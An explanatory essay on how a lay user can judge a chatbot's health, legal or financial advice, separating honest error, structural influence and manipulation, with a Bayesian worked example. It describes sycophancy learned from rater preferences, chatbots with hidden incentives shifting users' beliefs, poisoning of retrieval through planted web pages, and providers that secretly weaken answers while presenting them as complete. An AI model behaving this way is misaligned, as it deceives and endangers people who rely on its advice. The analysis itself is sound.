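# Judging a chatbot's high-stakes advice when you cannot check it

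## What the user sees and what lies behind an answer

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, run on large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text which words tend to follow others. People ask them about illness, law and money, where a wrong answer can do serious harm and the user often lacks the training to notice it. An answer can mislead because the system is mistaken, because the rules or commercial aims of the provider (the company that trains or runs the chatbot) shaped it, or because someone intends to steer the reader. The user may not be able to tell these causes apart from what appears in the chat window.

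Asking chatbots for high-stakes advice is common. In a June 2026 survey by the polling organisation Pew Research Center (2026), 51% of American adults said they use AI chatbots. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports from the same survey that 34% of all adults use them for at least one health purpose. The figures for law and money cover narrower groups. *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), from the British legal charity JUSTICE, counts 233 chatbot users among 1,428 people with a recent legal dispute. *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (Morga, 2026) describes a Gallup poll in which about one in five of those who had sought financial advice in the past year turned to AI, though its headline applies that figure to all Americans.

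A person at home at night might ask a chatbot whether their symptoms can wait until tomorrow, and which of two drugs their doctor offered for a longer-standing complaint suits them better. Both questions are realistic. In the Pew survey, 15% of adults used chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor, and 22% to get information about treatments. The Associated Press's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) describes an assistant principal in Alabama who works up to 70 hours a week and asks ChatGPT or Copilot whether an ailment is worth an appointment. The hour is realistic too. *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reports that seven in ten American health conversations take place outside the hours of 8am to 5pm, although 15 of the day's 24 hours fall outside that window.

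The first question has one dangerous wrong answer: "yes, it can wait" when it cannot. The opposite mistake means a lost night's sleep, some hours in a waiting room and perhaps a bill. The second question probably has more than one acceptable answer, since the doctor offered both drugs, and a case for one can sound as sensible as a case for the other. If something other than the patient's interest tips the answer towards the same drug every time, no single answer will look wrong, so this influence is harder to detect than it would be in answers to the first question.

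### A threat model for the person at home

Security engineers use threat modelling to think through what might go wrong. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, reduces it to four questions: what they are working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether they did that well. According to Tufts University, he first set out these questions in his book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*, and many organisations have since adopted them. The University of Wisconsin–Madison expands the first question into an inventory of users, active components, data and trust boundaries, where information passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust.

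Threat modeling does not require an engineer. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* recommends it to anyone concerned about the safety of their system. But engineers mostly use it on systems they can rebuild, and a person at home cannot rebuild a chatbot. For that person, a threat model has to describe what can go wrong for someone, through whom or what, by what means, and what that person can observe and do about it. It doesn't need to include an attacker. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* defines a threat in technology as an action that can cause harm, and notes that some specialists use the word for the actor behind it. The broader definition is more useful here because a chatbot that is simply wrong about a stroke can do as much harm as one that somebody has tampered with.

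A wrong answer to the first question could kill the person, and a wrong answer to the second could mean months on a drug with side effects that the other drug would have spared them. One of the people who shared their chats with JUSTICE stood to lose a whole rental deposit, which the landlord was claiming. Users mostly bear these losses themselves. In *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, describes general-purpose chatbots as unregulated, though tools set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. A financial planner whom Morga interviewed said that no AI is a fiduciary, an adviser with a legal duty to act in the client's interest.

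Harm can come from the model, which may be wrong without anyone intending it; from the provider, whose safety rules and sources of income, including advertising, may affect the answers; from a firm that offers the model under its own name; or from outsiders who write the web pages a chatbot draws on. It can also come from the user's question, since someone who types "I'm probably just tired, can this wait?" is suggesting the reply. Spivey, in *The hidden risks of asking AI for health advice*, reports on a team at Duke University that collected 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots. People asked leading questions, such as naming a diagnosis and asking for the next steps, or naming a drug and asking for the dose, when the diagnosis or drug might have been wrong. A doctor tends to ask what prompted such a question.

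The user sees only text, labels such as a model's name or a link to a source, and notices such as a warning that the chatbot makes mistakes. They can ask again, rephrase the question, or try another chatbot, but these all produce more text of the same kind. They can also seek help elsewhere, from an advice line, a pharmacist, a relative who can look at the rash, or the emergency department, though fewer of these are available at night. Most people do seek other help when they have time. The JUSTICE survey found that only 6% of chatbot users with legal disputes, which usually run for weeks, relied on AI alone.

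### The layers behind an answer

Seven layers shape an answer before it appears, starting with the training text. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) explain the mechanism for lay readers in *Ask ChatGPT*. Given the words so far, the model uses what it learned from the text to assign a probability to every possible next word. It picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it, and repeats until it picks an end marker. Because the choice is random, the same question can get different answers at different times. The model also picks up misinformation and bias from the text. NYU's *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough* summarises a study in which experts judged answers to 900 computer security questions and found outdated advice and a tendency to recommend security products too often. The study didn't cover medicine, but a drug that has been written about more may well have an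 advantage for that reason alone.

In the next stage of training, people compare answers and mark the ones they prefer. The provider trains a second model, the preference model, to predict their choices, then trains the chatbot's model further by rewarding answers that the preference model scores highly. The training therefore rewards what people liked, which only partly overlaps with what is correct. For the first question, asked at eleven at night, the answer that agrees with the user is "yes, go to bed". Wang and Kantarcioglu cite evidence that both human raters and preference models sometimes rate an answer that agrees with the user above a truthful one.

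Providers do work to counter this. OpenAI claims in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it then gave free users, had become better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. The claim bears on the first question, but it rests on OpenAI's own account of its evaluations.

Those two layers were in place before the person opened the app. The others act on the conversation itself, beginning with the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that the user usually can't see. Either the provider or a firm that has built a service on the provider's model writes these instructions. They might call for short answers, or for a recommendation to see a doctor whenever a symptom comes up. They might also keep the model from comparing branded drugs, and a person choosing between two prescriptions would then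 get a vague reply without learning why.

Stored memory adds details the software has kept from earlier chats. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that also lets American users connect their medical records. ChatGPT asks permission before using those records unless the user has chosen to always allow it, and a setting called Temporary Chat prevents new memories from being created. The company warns that a medication may remain listed after the person has stopped taking it. This matters a good deal for the second question, because a drug the person stopped taking last year could count against one of the two options.

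Many chatbots also search the web and feed the pages they find into the model along with the question. A health official at the University of California San Diego told the Associated Press that users now get an executive summary instead of combing through ten, twenty or thirty links. The summary saves time, but users no longer see the results it left out, including any that disagreed with it.

Safety filters are separate programs that check the question, the draft answer or both. They can block an answer, replace it with a standard warning or put an emergency number above it. For someone with chest pain, that number may be the most useful line on the screen. But if someone asks for the highest safe dose of one of the two drugs, a filter meant to prevent overdoses may remove the figure.

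Finally, the choice of model determines which training shapes the answer. In July 2026 OpenAI gave free users GPT-5.5 Instant and offered paying users GPT-5.6 Sol, which it described as its strongest model yet for health. The Decoder's *Over five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health* supposes that many users rely on weaker versions. A provider can also switch models partway through a conversation, sometimes without telling the user.

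| Layer | Who controls it | What reaches the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Provider | Nothing |
| Human ratings | Provider, through its raters | Nothing |
| System prompt | Provider, or the firm that offers the service | Usually nothing |
| Stored memory | Provider's software and the user's settings | A settings page, sometimes a permission request |
| Retrieved web pages | The search tool and whoever wrote the pages | Often links, but not the pages left out |
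| Safety filters | Provider | A refusal or warning, if the filter acts openly |
| Choice of model | Provider, partly the user's subscription | Often a name or label |

Even what the user can see comes mostly from the provider. A model's name or a permission request is the company's statement about its own system, and the user has nothing to check it against. Links are easier to check, since anyone can open the page and see whether it supports the chatbot's claim.

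### Ground truth, and when this user gets to see it

Answering Shostack's last question, whether one did the job well, requires ground truth, meaning the correct answer, known independently of the system being judged. A chatbot does not supply ground truth by repeating its answer when the user types "are you sure?" User satisfaction is also a poor substitute. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of people who use chatbots for health information call it extremely or very helpful and 48% somewhat helpful, but people can find an answer helpful without ever learning whether it was right. In a survey that Wang and Kantarcioglu cite, 10% of users reported that following ChatGPT's guidance had harmed them, a figure that can only include harm they noticed and traced back to the chatbot.

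Advice also needs more than true sentences to be correct. Spivey describes a user who asked how to carry out a medical procedure at home. The chatbot correctly warned that only professionals should do it, then gave step-by-step instructions. The researchers at NYU propose judging advice by what happens if the user follows it. By that standard, the ground truth for the first question is whether waiting would leave this person worse off, given a medical history they may not have typed in.

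Users can sometimes check an answer immediately, such as a dose against the leaflet or a deadline against the solicitor's letter. Even when a question seems impossible to check, someone may be able to settle part of it at home. In a case OpenAI published, a woman in San Francisco asked ChatGPT about her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost vision and whose family blamed fatigue. ChatGPT warned of a hypertensive crisis, meaning dangerously high blood pressure, and a possible stroke. Her mother then measured her blood pressure with a cuff, which gave the family evidence that didn't depend on the chatbot. The reading supported the warning, and she went to hospital. OpenAI chose this case, so it doesn't show how often such answers are right.

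More often, people find out what their symptoms meant only after they have decided whether to wait or go to the hospital, either the next morning or from the hospital's tests. Even then, they may not learn how much danger they were in. Suppose the symptoms carried a one in twenty chance of something serious, and the person waited and woke up well. They would have no way to tell this from having never been in danger. They know that waiting did no harm this time, and may easily conclude that the chatbot gives sound advice.

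For the second question, the user may never learn whether the answer was right. They can't live through the same months on both drugs, and if they switch later, the illness may have changed by then. A clinical trial can establish which drug works better on average, and a pharmacist can rule out a bad combination with something else they take. But which drug suits this person also depends on how much they mind drowsiness, say, compared with weight gain, and nobody can look that up. Someone who compared the answers given to thousands of patients might notice that they favour one drug more often than the patients' circumstances explain, but the user sees only their own answer, which reads perfectly well.

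## Error, structural influence and manipulation told apart

Even if someone compared thousands of answers and found that a chatbot favours one of the two drugs, they wouldn't know why. The training text might cover that drug more fully, the provider might earn something when people buy it, or a marketer might have planted praise for it on pages that the chatbot reads. Each explanation needs a different remedy, and telling them apart requires exact definitions.

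An honest error is a false or unsuitable answer that serves nobody's aim. Structural influence is a consistent shift in answers caused by the provider's rules or commercial aims, with no intent to deceive this user about this claim. Manipulation is steering a user towards a belief or act that someone else has chosen, by means that work only if the user does not notice them.

Error, structural influence and manipulation differ in whether the distortion serves anyone's aim, whether that aim is to influence what this user believes or does, and whether the influence would fail if the user saw it.

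| | Serves an aim? | Directed at this user's belief or act? | Fails if seen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | No | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Structural influence | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open persuasion, for comparison | Yes | Yes | No |

An answer can benefit someone even if their aims did not shape it. If a model learned outdated side-effect figures that happen to make drug A look better, the drug's maker gains, but the answer is still an honest error because the maker's wish to sell the drug played no part in it. A provider's wish to keep subscribers, by contrast, can shape answers, though the provider may not care what this patient believes about drowsiness.

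The test is whether the influence would fail if the user saw who tilted the answer and why. Seeing that the answer is false can't be the test, because nearly any false answer loses its force once the user knows it is false. A recommendation for drug A that looks like neutral advice would lose much of its pull if the user learned that the drug's maker had paid for it, whereas a labelled advert can still persuade someone who knows about the payment.

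### Lies and bullshit

People sometimes complain that a chatbot lied to them. Philosophers traditionally define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that someone else will believe it. A liar therefore needs a view about what is true. In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described speakers who don't care what is true, such as a student who tries to sound knowledgeable without having done the reading. Some of what the student says may well be true. In a passage reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt explains that a lie misrepresents the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them, whereas a bullshitter misrepresents what he is trying to do.

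In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) applied Frankfurt's idea of bullshit to language models. They found two accounts of it in his work, which they called soft and hard bullshit. Soft bullshit is speech produced with indifference to its truth but without any intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, while hard bullshit includes that intention.

Hicks and colleagues' argument that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit doesn't depend on whether the program has a mind. If it has no intentions, it can't intend to convey the truth. If it does have intentions, they argue, these match what its makers built it to do, which is to continue a text convincingly. Its output is often true because people write true things more often than chance would produce, but the truth is a by-product. The same three philosophers add in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting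 Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* that a chatbot is bullshitting even when it gets things right.

They also reject the usual words for a chatbot's falsehoods. "Hallucination" suggests a faulty perception, but a language model doesn't perceive anything. "Confabulation" suggests that the program fills gaps only when it goes wrong, but it produces true sentences the same way. "Confabulation" is still useful if it only describes a pattern in the outputs, where the chatbot invents an answer that tends to change when the user asks again.

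Frankfurt's emphasis on indifference to truth misses some cases. A press officer may check every sentence, because a false one would cause trouble, and still be talking only to fill the time. *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Routledge, 2025) makes the main objection to applying the idea to chatbots. Routledge argues that a bullshitter pursues an ulterior motive without regard for truth, and that the concept makes no sense without the motive. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to its truth, but nobody accuses him of bullshitting. Models can also track truth indirectly, as a compass helps people find geographic north although it responds only to the Earth's magnetic field. For example, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the true one. Routledge develops the case in a journal article, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), which calls the bullshit critique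 of chatbots incoherent in its broader aims.

Routledge is right that indifference to truth doesn't make an instrument unreliable. A model's accuracy depends on its training text and on what the provider rewards afterwards, and a provider that rewards correct warnings about urgent symptoms is training the model to be accurate about them. Calling every output bullshit, true or false, also doesn't help a person at home tell an outdated side-effect figure from a paid recommendation. The term "hard bullshit" is more useful because it refers to answers that mislead people about what the speaker, or the company behind the speaker, is doing.

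"Hallucination" can become just as broad. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) list invented facts, made-up references, flattery and poorer answers to badly typed questions as types of hallucination. The list works well for their purpose, which is to get regulators to look beyond factual accuracy. But because it groups answers by what is wrong with them, it doesn't show whether an overly reassuring reply came from a gap in the training text or from a company's decision to please its customers.

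### Hidden influence and faulty states of mind

Most accounts of manipulation began with people influencing other people. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making" and contrasts it with persuasion and coercion. A manager at a car dealership who wants her staff to work late can persuade them by arguing that long summer evenings bring in more customers, or by offering overtime pay. They know what she is doing and can say no. If she threatens their jobs, she is coercing them, and they know that too. A manipulator hides the influence, so that people act for someone else's reasons while believing they are acting for their own.

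Deception, meaning causing someone to hold a false belief, is only one way to manipulate them. A manipulator can also say only true things, for example by dwelling on unimportant facts until they seem important, or by mentioning that a person's friends all think the same.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), a shorter article by the same authors, adds a requirement to the definition that the influence work by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. In the longer article, targeting only makes manipulation worse, and hidden influence aimed at everybody still counts. The longer article's definition suits chatbots better, because a marketer who plants a page praising drug A needn't know anything about the patient who eventually reads the chatbot's answer.

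The philosopher Robert Noggle looks instead at the mind of the person being influenced. In *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), he starts from the everyday idea of getting someone to do what they were not initially inclined to do. In his theory, as Susser and colleagues summarise it, beliefs, desires and emotions work like levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, desires should be for things the person has reason to want, and emotions should fit the situation. Manipulating someone means pushing a lever away from its ideal setting. Several tactics at the start of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) fit this theory, including exaggerating the advantages of one option and making someone feel guilty for preferring the other.

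Susser and colleagues object with two examples. In the first, you ought not to drink, and your friends show you the finest martinis. They have made you want something you have reason to avoid, but they have not manipulated you, because you can see exactly what they are doing. In the second, friends who want to keep you sober quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You decide not to drink, which is the better decision by your own standards, yet they have manipulated you. If both verdicts are right, faulty states of mind are neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation.

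Defining manipulation as hidden influence also has counterexamples. Many people would call a blatant guilt trip manipulative even though it is in the open. Susser and colleagues answer that someone who knows about the pressure either can't resist it, which makes it coercion, or can resist and gives in for bad reasons. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, treat covertness as a good proxy that sometimes fails. Their view seems closer to the truth, since a person can notice a guilt trip without noticing how strongly it is moving them. Requiring that the means work only if unseen leaves out open emotional pressure. That omission is tolerable for someone with nothing but a chat window, because they can at least try to discount pressure they can see.

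The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises a different difficulty, about what exactly has to be disclosed. When a government puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packs, must it also explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues think not, because people rely on ordinary assumptions and everyone can roughly guess why the warnings are there. If it turned out that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print them so that smokers would drink instead, that assumption would be false and smokers would rightly feel manipulated.

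People have fewer ordinary assumptions about how chatbots produce their answers. A patient comparing two drugs probably supposes that the answer reflects medical evidence, but may assume nothing about system prompts or human raters. Few users could explain how a model works, and that ignorance alone can't make every answer manipulation. Asking whether the influence would fail if the reader saw it limits the relevant facts to those that would stop the answer from influencing that reader. A payment from the maker of drug A is such a fact, but the number of layers in the network is not.

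### Whether a model can intend anything

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires someone to intend the influence to stay hidden. A program without intentions could then serve as a manipulator's tool but never be a manipulator. Noggle's theory has the same consequence. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls it influencer-centred because it requires an agent who intentionally affects another person's attitudes. The theory also judges influence by the influencer's own ideals, so a salesman who sincerely believed every exaggeration about drug A would not be manipulating anyone. The philosopher Anne Barnhill instead bases the ideals on the target's self-interest.

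Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, worry that such accounts leave out systems that learn manipulative behaviour although no designer wanted it. They describe manipulation along four dimensions. There is an incentive if the behaviour raises the system's reward in training. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. They assess harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they stress that this implies nothing about consciousness or moral status.

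Intent in this thin sense is at least partly testable. Carroll and colleagues point to work by Kenton and colleagues, who identify agents by checking whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A system that adapts to keep or increase its influence on a person appears to be planning. Suppose a model praised drug A to most people but, with a user who distrusted praise, cast doubt on drug B instead. A habit of praising drug A would not explain the switch. A separate definition of intent by the researcher Henry Ashton, which draws on criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. Checking foresight means looking inside the model, and Carroll and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to do that.

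Hicks and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's intent might come from its design. Developers honed it by something like artificial selection, and philosophers have long linked selection and function to how minds aim at things. Under Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", people may also describe a system as wanting or believing things when that helps them predict it. On either view, ChatGPT could count as aiming to pass for an ordinary conversation partner, which would make its output hard bullshit. They admit that this depends on controversial views about the mind. In their Scientific American article, they also warn that crediting programs with agency may shift blame away from the people who build and use them.

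Lawyers can avoid part of the dispute. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) answers the objection that an AI lacks intention by pointing to the designer's intention, or to foreseeable harm, as in negligence. The first answer is weaker when a system acts in ways its designer didn't plan. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that even a person can manipulate without being aware of it, if they have an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it, a standard that a company could also meet.

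Functional definitions classify behaviour by whether it occurs because of its effect on the user, without requiring a guilty mind. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) comes close to this by defining AI manipulation as a system covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from that person. The paper builds on work by Shen and colleagues, who found that agents with hidden incentives measurably shifted users' beliefs, at least in the short term, during everyday advice conversations. The behaviour is easy to classify in such research because the researchers know the hidden incentive, but a patient at home lacks that knowledge.

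Definitions of manipulation have drawbacks whether or not they include intent. Franklin and colleagues favour including it because it separates systems that manipulate incidentally from those that do so "purposefully", the word on which they base their reading of the EU's AI Act. But nobody can yet test for intent reliably, so a definition that requires it may miss manipulation that a system has learned. A definition without intent covers too much. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that tries out random behaviour during training and once does something covert, harmful and rewarding, which looks more like an accident than manipulation. They also mention programs that choose maths exercises, which have an incentive to change what students believe and would be useless without one.

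The main weakness of their account is that it doesn't settle which of the four dimensions manipulation requires. They concede that an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary, and that people will disagree about which changes in belief are harmful. For the patient choosing a drug, a workable compromise is to call the advice manipulative when a person or firm chose the hidden aim, and to count a model as the "someone else" only where there is evidence that it plans around the user's reactions. The patient's loss is the same in both cases, but who is responsible for it and what would stop it are different.

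### Four hard cases

The first case is a model that has learned to agree with people because raters preferred agreeable answers, a form of sycophancy. It agrees with the person at home that they are probably just tired. This isn't manipulation under a definition that requires intent, since nobody planned for this person to stay at home. A functional definition may count it as manipulation, because training kept the behaviour for its effect on people, and flattery works badly on those who see through it. By the three questions, it is structural influence. The aim of pleasing users explains the answer, but agreeing with someone who was convinced they were having a stroke would serve that aim equally well. If the provider knew about the problem and kept it because it sold subscriptions, the provider might be a manipulator by Baron's standard of recklessness.

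A true answer can leave out the best option. The chatbot might compare the two drugs accurately but never mention that physiotherapy would probably help this patient more. In a similar example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real recent crashes. True statements can be manipulative on all of these accounts of manipulation, but the omission alone doesn't show its cause. If the training text had little on physiotherapy, this is an honest error. If the provider allows the chatbot to discuss only treatments that a doctor has offered, it is structural influence. If the maker of drug A paid to keep physiotherapy out of the answer, it is manipulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a search engine that hides results from people who depend on it could be exerting coercive power. Manipulation seems the better word here, because people under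 coercion know that someone has narrowed their choices, and this patient doesn't.

In the third case, a model that nobody built to mislead finds a web page that a marketer planted and repeats its claim about drug A. Anyone who examined only the model would find an error. But the marketer chose what the reader would come to believe, and the page works because the reader takes it for independent evidence. Frankfurt held that bullshit remains bullshit when someone else repeats it, because its character comes from whoever originated it. By the same reasoning, the marketer is manipulating the reader through the model. If the company had signed the page and the chatbot had passed on that fact, the influence would have been open persuasion. A functional definition based only on how developers trained the model would miss this case, because the selection happened outside the model.

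The hardest case is a provider that secretly weakens answers for safety reasons. Suppose it fears that some people will use information about the highest safe dose to harm themselves, so it makes the model reply vaguely to everyone. The provider doesn't want to give this patient a false belief about the dose, so the vagueness about the dose is structural influence. But if the chatbot presents the vague reply as the best it can do, and the provider wants users to believe that, the provider is also misleading them about what the system is doing. That fits hard bullshit, and the concealment is manipulation if its purpose is to keep people from looking for the figure elsewhere. If the provider deliberately made the model state a false dose, that claim would itself be manipulative. Manipulation with a good motive is still manipulation. Susser and colleagues accept that someone might justifiably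 manipulate a kidnapper to save the victim, but they still call it manipulation and hold that its harm has to be weighed against the benefit. An open refusal would avoid the problem, since the patient would know to ask a pharmacist.

### One sentence, several causes

In the case of the secret safety measure, structural influence shapes what the answer contains, and the provider also manipulates the user by misrepresenting that answer. Different causes can also produce the same claim. Suppose the sentence "Drug A does not cause drowsiness" is false. A model might produce it because old articles in its training text were wrong. The provider might have told the model to keep answers short and reassuring, so that "rarely, at low doses" regularly shrinks to "does not". Or a marketer might have planted the claim on a page that the search tool retrieved. In all three cases the user reads the same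 words, and a patient who drives to work the next morning faces the same risk.

Suppose that all three are true of the same answer. The old articles made the claim likely, the planted page made it more likely, and the instruction to reassure removed the qualification that might have made the patient cautious. There is then no single real cause, so it is better to ask what would have happened without each of them. If the chatbot would have mentioned drowsiness without the planted page, the marketer's manipulation caused the omission. If the old articles alone would have produced the same answer, the marketer still tried to manipulate the patient but changed nothing. Susser and colleagues make the same distinction when they call manipulation a "success concept", which applies only when the attempt affects someone's decision. They speak of manipulative practices when they mean the attempt alone.

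Overlapping causes also make bad advice harder to fix. The search company might remove the planted page, but the chatbot could still give the same false answer because the old articles remain in the training text. A provider might correct the medical facts, but the model could still drop warnings to sound reassuring. An engineer with access to the system could change one thing at a time and compare the results, but the patient can't remove a page from the search results or rewrite the hidden instructions, and has only the sentence about drug A to judge by.

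## What answers can and cannot reveal about their cause

The patient who reads that drug A does not cause drowsiness cannot see whether that sentence came from old articles, an instruction to reassure or a planted page. They can still reason about the cause, because some causes are more common than others and some would explain the answer better. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines these two considerations and shows when an answer contains no evidence about its cause.

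### Weighing the causes with Bayes' rule

In symbols, the rule is:

P(cause | observation) = P(cause) × P(observation | cause) ÷ P(observation)

The vertical bar means "given". P(cause) is the prior, the probability of the cause before the user looks at the answer. The left side is the posterior, the probability of the cause after the user takes the observation into account.

Suppose that 85% of answers to questions like the patient's are sound, meaning true and suitable. Another 10% are wrong because of honest error, 4% because of structural influence and 1% because of manipulation. For simplicity, assume that each answer has one main cause. All the probabilities in this calculation are assumptions, not findings from a study, and only illustrate the reasoning.

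The patient receives a fluent, confident answer. Assume that 90% of sound answers read this way, as do 70% of honest errors, 90% of structurally influenced answers and 95% of manipulative ones. Of 10,000 answers, 8,500 are sound, 1,000 are errors, 400 are structurally influenced and 100 are manipulative. The fluent, confident ones then include 7,650 sound answers, 700 errors, 360 structurally influenced answers and 95 manipulative ones. Of these 8,805 answers, about 87% are sound, 8% are errors, 4% are structurally influenced and 1% are manipulative. The patient has learned almost nothing, because nearly everything a chatbot writes is fluent, whatever its cause.

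Now suppose someone asks whether their symptoms can wait until tomorrow, and the chatbot says yes. In a new chat, they describe the same symptoms and ask whether they should go to hospital tonight. It says yes again, reversing its earlier advice. Assume the probability of a reversal is 0.05 if the original answer was sound, 0.50 if it was an honest error, 0.30 under structural influence and 0.02 under manipulation. Among the same 10,000 answers, reversals follow 425 sound ones, 500 errors, 120 structurally influenced ones and 2 manipulative ones. Of these 1,047 cases, about 41% began with a sound answer, 48% with an error, 11% with structural influence and 0.2% with manipulation.

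| Cause of the original answer | Prior | Chance of a fluent answer | Posterior after a fluent answer | Chance of a reversal | Posterior after a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (sound answer) | 85% | 0.90 | 87% | 0.05 | 41% |
| Honest error | 10% | 0.70 | 8% | 0.50 | 48% |
| Structural influence | 4% | 0.90 | 4% | 0.30 | 11% |
| Manipulation | 1% | 0.95 | 1% | 0.02 | 0.2% |

The reversal matters much more than the fluency because its likelihood ratio is larger. This ratio is the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under another. A reversal is ten times as probable after an error as after a sound answer (0.50 against 0.05), so it multiplies the odds of error against soundness by ten, from 10:85 to 100:85. Fluency multiplies the odds of manipulation against soundness by only 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06.

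A contradiction points to error because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge has little to keep its answer consistent. It continues the text it receives, so asking whether to wait tends to produce a different answer from asking whether to go to hospital. Structural influence may or may not produce a contradiction, depending on its form. A model that has learned to please will follow the hint in each question, but one with a rule against comparing branded drugs will give the same evasive reply both times.

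A careful manipulator wants the user to end up with a particular belief. Someone paid to promote drug A gains nothing if the chatbot recommends drug A in the afternoon and drug B in the evening, so they will try to make it recommend drug A however the question is worded. A less careful manipulator, such as a marketer, might plant a page that affects the answer only when the question contains certain words, so rewording the question could reverse the answer. If the chance of a reversal under manipulation were 0.50 instead of 0.02, seeing one would raise the probability of manipulation from 1% to nearly 5%.

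The result depends most on the chance that a sound answer reverses. If that chance were 0.01, then after a reversal the original answer would have a 12% probability of being sound and a 71% probability of being an error. If it were 0.15, those probabilities would be 67% and 26%, so a reversal would not mean that the first answer was probably mistaken. The higher value may well fit the choice between two drugs. When both are reasonable, a competent adviser can make a fair case for whichever one the patient asks about, and the patient may mistake the two cases for a contradiction.

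If the user counts the fluency of the original answer as well as the reversal, and the two are independent given the cause, soundness is slightly more probable than error, at 45% to 42%. Error's lead in the table therefore means little. The more stable result is that a reversal makes both error and structural influence much more probable.

### When different causes produce the same answers

For some pairs of causes, the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever the user asks, so even a long conversation leaves the odds unchanged. Economists and statisticians call this observational equivalence, and they worked out its implications long before language models existed.

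*The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersol, 1950) distinguishes what a researcher observes from the hidden structure that generates it. A structure consists of the probabilities of the hidden variables and the relationships that link them to the observed ones. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they give the observed variables the same probabilities. More data let a researcher estimate those probabilities more precisely, but even a researcher who knew them perfectly could not tell which of the two structures produced them.

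For a chatbot, the observed variable is the text on the screen, and the hidden variables include the training text, the system prompt and the pages the search tool retrieved. Old articles and a planted page might both produce the answer "Drug A does not cause drowsiness" but lead to different answers about the drug's effect on the liver. Two causes are equivalent for the user only if they would produce the same answers, equally often, to every question the user could ask.

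Dufour and Hsiao (2008) explain the problem with a subtraction in *identification*, an economics dictionary entry. Suppose the average of the observed data equals one hidden quantity minus another. The data can reveal the difference but not the two quantities, since 5 minus 2 and 4 minus 1 both give 3. Similarly, in the patient's case, the training text might tilt the chatbot towards drug A while an instruction tilts it towards drug B. The user would see only the net tilt. To work out the effect of the training text, the user would also need to know the strength of the instruction, which the data can't reveal.

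Bayes' rule does not solve this problem. Dufour and Hsiao point out that an experiment can change the probabilities of a hidden quantity only if the data depend on it in a way that identifies it. The posterior odds between two equivalent causes are therefore the same as the prior odds. The user has learned nothing about which cause is responsible, though having a posterior can make it look otherwise. Patients who start out disagreeing about how likely planted pages are will disagree just as much after a hundred questions.

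Koopmans and Reiersol accept assumptions that rest on prior knowledge of the subject, and perhaps on simplicity, but they warn researchers against choosing assumptions to make the interesting question answerable. Assuming that no marketer would bother with this drug, just to remove the problem, would be an example.

Whether two explanations can be told apart can also depend on fine details. Koopmans and Reiersol consider two quantities that have a straight-line relationship but can be measured only with error. If the errors and the true values all follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, a researcher cannot determine the slope of the line from any amount of data, but can if the true values follow some other distribution. Similarly, two causes of bad advice might be impossible to distinguish with one set of questions but easy to distinguish with another, so a user who sees no difference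 between them has not shown that none exists.

Even when evidence fits several explanations equally well, it can settle any point on which they all agree. If a chatbot says a drug doesn't cause drowsiness but the leaflet in the box lists it as a common side effect, the patient can reject the claim as false without knowing whether it came from an old article, an instruction or a marketer.

The claim that a chatbot's answers can fit several causes equally well concerns one kind of evidence, the text of the answers, and rival causes that anyone can name. An engineer who can open the system prompt has other evidence, and may easily tell apart causes that the patient cannot. The claim does not depend on the much broader thesis, long debated by philosophers of science, that all evidence leaves every theory underdetermined, meaning that rival theories would fit it equally well. In *Must Evidence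 Underdetermine Theory?*, Norton (2003) calls that thesis little more than speculation and blames it on a poor account of how people reason from evidence.

### How an adviser with other interests can sound honest

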